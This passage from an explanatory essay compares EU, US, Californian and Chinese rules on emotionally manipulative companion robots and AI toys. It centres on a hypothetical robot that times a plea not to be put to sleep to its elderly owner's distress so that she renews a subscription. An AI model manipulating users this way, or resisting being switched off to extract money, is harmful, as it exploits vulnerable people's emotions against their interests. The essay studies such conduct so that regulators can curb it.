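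China's internet regulator went much further in draft rules on human-like interactive AI published in December 2025. The draft covers products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally through text, images, sound or video. That would include a talking robot, but it is less clear whether it would include one that communicates by touch. The draft forbids makers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal. It also bars "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, bars emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave, and calls for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. These provisions address engagement optimisation directly, but because they are still in draft, they are a better guide to the regulator's aims than to makers' current duties.

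In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those involving robots. To prove that a practice is unfair, it must show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In the closest example, the dating company Match Group used notices suggesting that "someone likes you" to sell subscriptions. Chen and Hiniker report that the company became subject to a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. Deception is harder to prove with a robot, because its owner already knows that its affection is artificial, while Match Group's notices misled people about other people.

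### Brain data and AI toys

State laws on neural data would apply to some robots with EEG headsets, but the laws differ in scope. California protects measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system and lets people limit how companies use them. Colorado protects neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. Colorado's law might therefore not protect brain signals that a robot reads only to judge its owner's mood.

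Neither law is aimed at how the robot uses its owner's feelings. Elina Sidorenko, a member of Russia's presidential human rights council, similarly says that lawmakers keep discussing data and consent while the risk from humanoid companions moves towards manipulation of behaviour (РАПСИ, *Сидоренко предупредила о риске манипуляций человекоподобными роботами-компаньонами*, 2026).

Some bills take a blunter approach. California's SB 867, introduced in January 2026, proposed a four-year ban on selling or making toys that contain companion chatbots. The state would only have to prove that a toy contained such a chatbot, not how it affected a child. But the ban would also cover toys that have no subscription and don't manipulate children when they say goodbye. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would bar minors from using AI companions.

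| Law or proposal | Covers a physical robot? | Reaches engagement optimisation? | Who must prove what? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | Yes, if it uses AI | Only with significant harm | Regulator: distorted behaviour and harm |
| EU high-risk rules on emotion recognition | Yes, from December 2027 | Not directly | Maker: that it meets the requirements |
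| EU duty to disclose AI | Yes, including robot pets | No | Maker: that the AI is obvious, if it gives no notice |
| California SB 243 | If it converses | No | Injured user: a violation and an injury |
| China's 2025 draft | If it converses | Yes | Large services: that they have assessed their safety |
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Yes | If unfair or deceptive | FTC: for unfairness, an injury people couldn't reasonably avoid |
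| State neural-data laws | If it measures nerve or brain activity | No | Regulator: misuse of the data |
| California SB 867, as introduced | If it is a toy with a companion chatbot | By banning the toy | State: what the toy contains |

### A robot that reads a pulse and begs for a renewal

Suppose a woman of 70 wears a wristband that sends her pulse to her companion robot. The robot's software has learned that owners are more likely to pay when they are upset. One evening her pulse suggests distress, so the robot leans against her and begs her not to let it go to sleep. She renews her subscription for a year at €240.

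Suppose too that the maker has run a trial in which 60% of 10,000 owners who heard the plea renewed, compared with 50% of a similar group who got a plain notice. The plea produced about 1,000 extra renewals, worth €240,000. But 5,000 of the 6,000 owners who renewed after the plea would probably have done so anyway. If the woman sued, the trial would suggest only a one-in-six chance that the plea had changed her decision.

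Under the EU's manipulation ban, the hidden timing looks like a manipulative technique, and the maker's own trial is good evidence that it changed decisions. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* reported that the Commission's 2025 guidelines would stop websites using AI to trick people into spending money, but the ban requires significant harm, and for most people €240 probably isn't enough. A regulator could point out that the ban mentions harm to a group and try to add up all 1,000 losses, but it's unclear whether a court would accept that. The ban on exploiting vulnerability might cover her age, but it also requires significant harm.

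The EU's other AI rules help her even less. Reading her emotions at home is legal, and the robot can meet the disclosure requirement by telling her it is AI, which she already knows. European data-protection law is more useful because her pulse may count as health data, which a company usually needs her explicit consent to use.

Her best argument in Europe rests on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older law that wasn't written for AI. It forbids aggressive selling that impairs a consumer's freedom of choice through undue influence, and it doesn't require significant harm. It also bans traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood depends on a sale. That ban doesn't literally cover a robot that objects to being put to sleep, since the robot isn't a trader and isn't losing a job, but the appeal to pity is the same.

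In California, the plea wouldn't breach SB 243 if the operator had met its disclosure and safety duties. The state's neural-data rules probably wouldn't apply either, because a pulse measures the heart rather than nerve activity. The FTC would have a better chance of winning a case than she would, because it has long accepted that small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. If the maker replied that she could easily have said no, the agency would need the trial data and timing logs to show why refusing was harder than it looked. China's draft fits the case most closely, because a plea timed to a moment of distress is a good example of an emotional trap.

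A narrower rule that forbade companion robots to ask their owners for money would make most of this argument unnecessary. A recording of the plea would prove the violation, and nobody would have to measure the owner's distress, estimate what she would otherwise have done or decide whether €240 was significant. The maker could still ask her for money by email.

### Would broad rules hurt therapeutic robots?

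Therapists have good reason to worry about broad rules. Paro is meant to change how people with dementia feel, and a robot coach for an autistic child has to hold the child's attention. A law against emotional influence, or against encouraging attachment, could ban these robots along with the ones that beg for money. Berzuk and colleagues also note that a child may need many sessions with a robot to benefit, so even a limit on long-term use could keep the therapy from working.

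Disclosure can also cause trouble. The EU guidelines favour periodic reminders for older people, but a woman with dementia who is calmly stroking a robot cat may be confused or upset if it keeps announcing that it is AI. The Commission asks makers to adapt notices to their users and the setting, which might allow a visible label and an explanation from a carer instead, though the guidelines don't address this case.

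Lawmakers could exempt therapeutic robots. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and school already makes an exception for medical and safety uses, and Babel and colleagues would likewise permit more humanlike pretence where it serves someone's health. But the maker of almost any companion robot can claim that it improves wellbeing. Realbotix already sells its talking humanoids as a remedy for loneliness. If a wellness label were enough to qualify, the exemption would cover most of the market.

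It would be better to aim the rules at features that therapy doesn't need. Paro can calm someone without asking her to renew a subscription, and the residents in the Australian trial had 15-minute sessions that ended on schedule. A ban on emotional sales appeals, resisting goodbyes and rewarding time spent would barely affect those sessions. The ban should also cover clinical robots, because patients have even less protection against a robot that pleads with them.

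One case that would still be hard is a robot exercise coach, which may need to encourage a tired patient to do five more minutes. That looks a lot like resisting a goodbye. The difference is that a physiotherapist can set the five minutes in advance, check whether the patient's walking improves and tell the robot to stop. Lawmakers could require a maker that wants an exception to show that someone outside the company controls the goal in this way, and that the robot measures the patient's progress rather than how long she stays.
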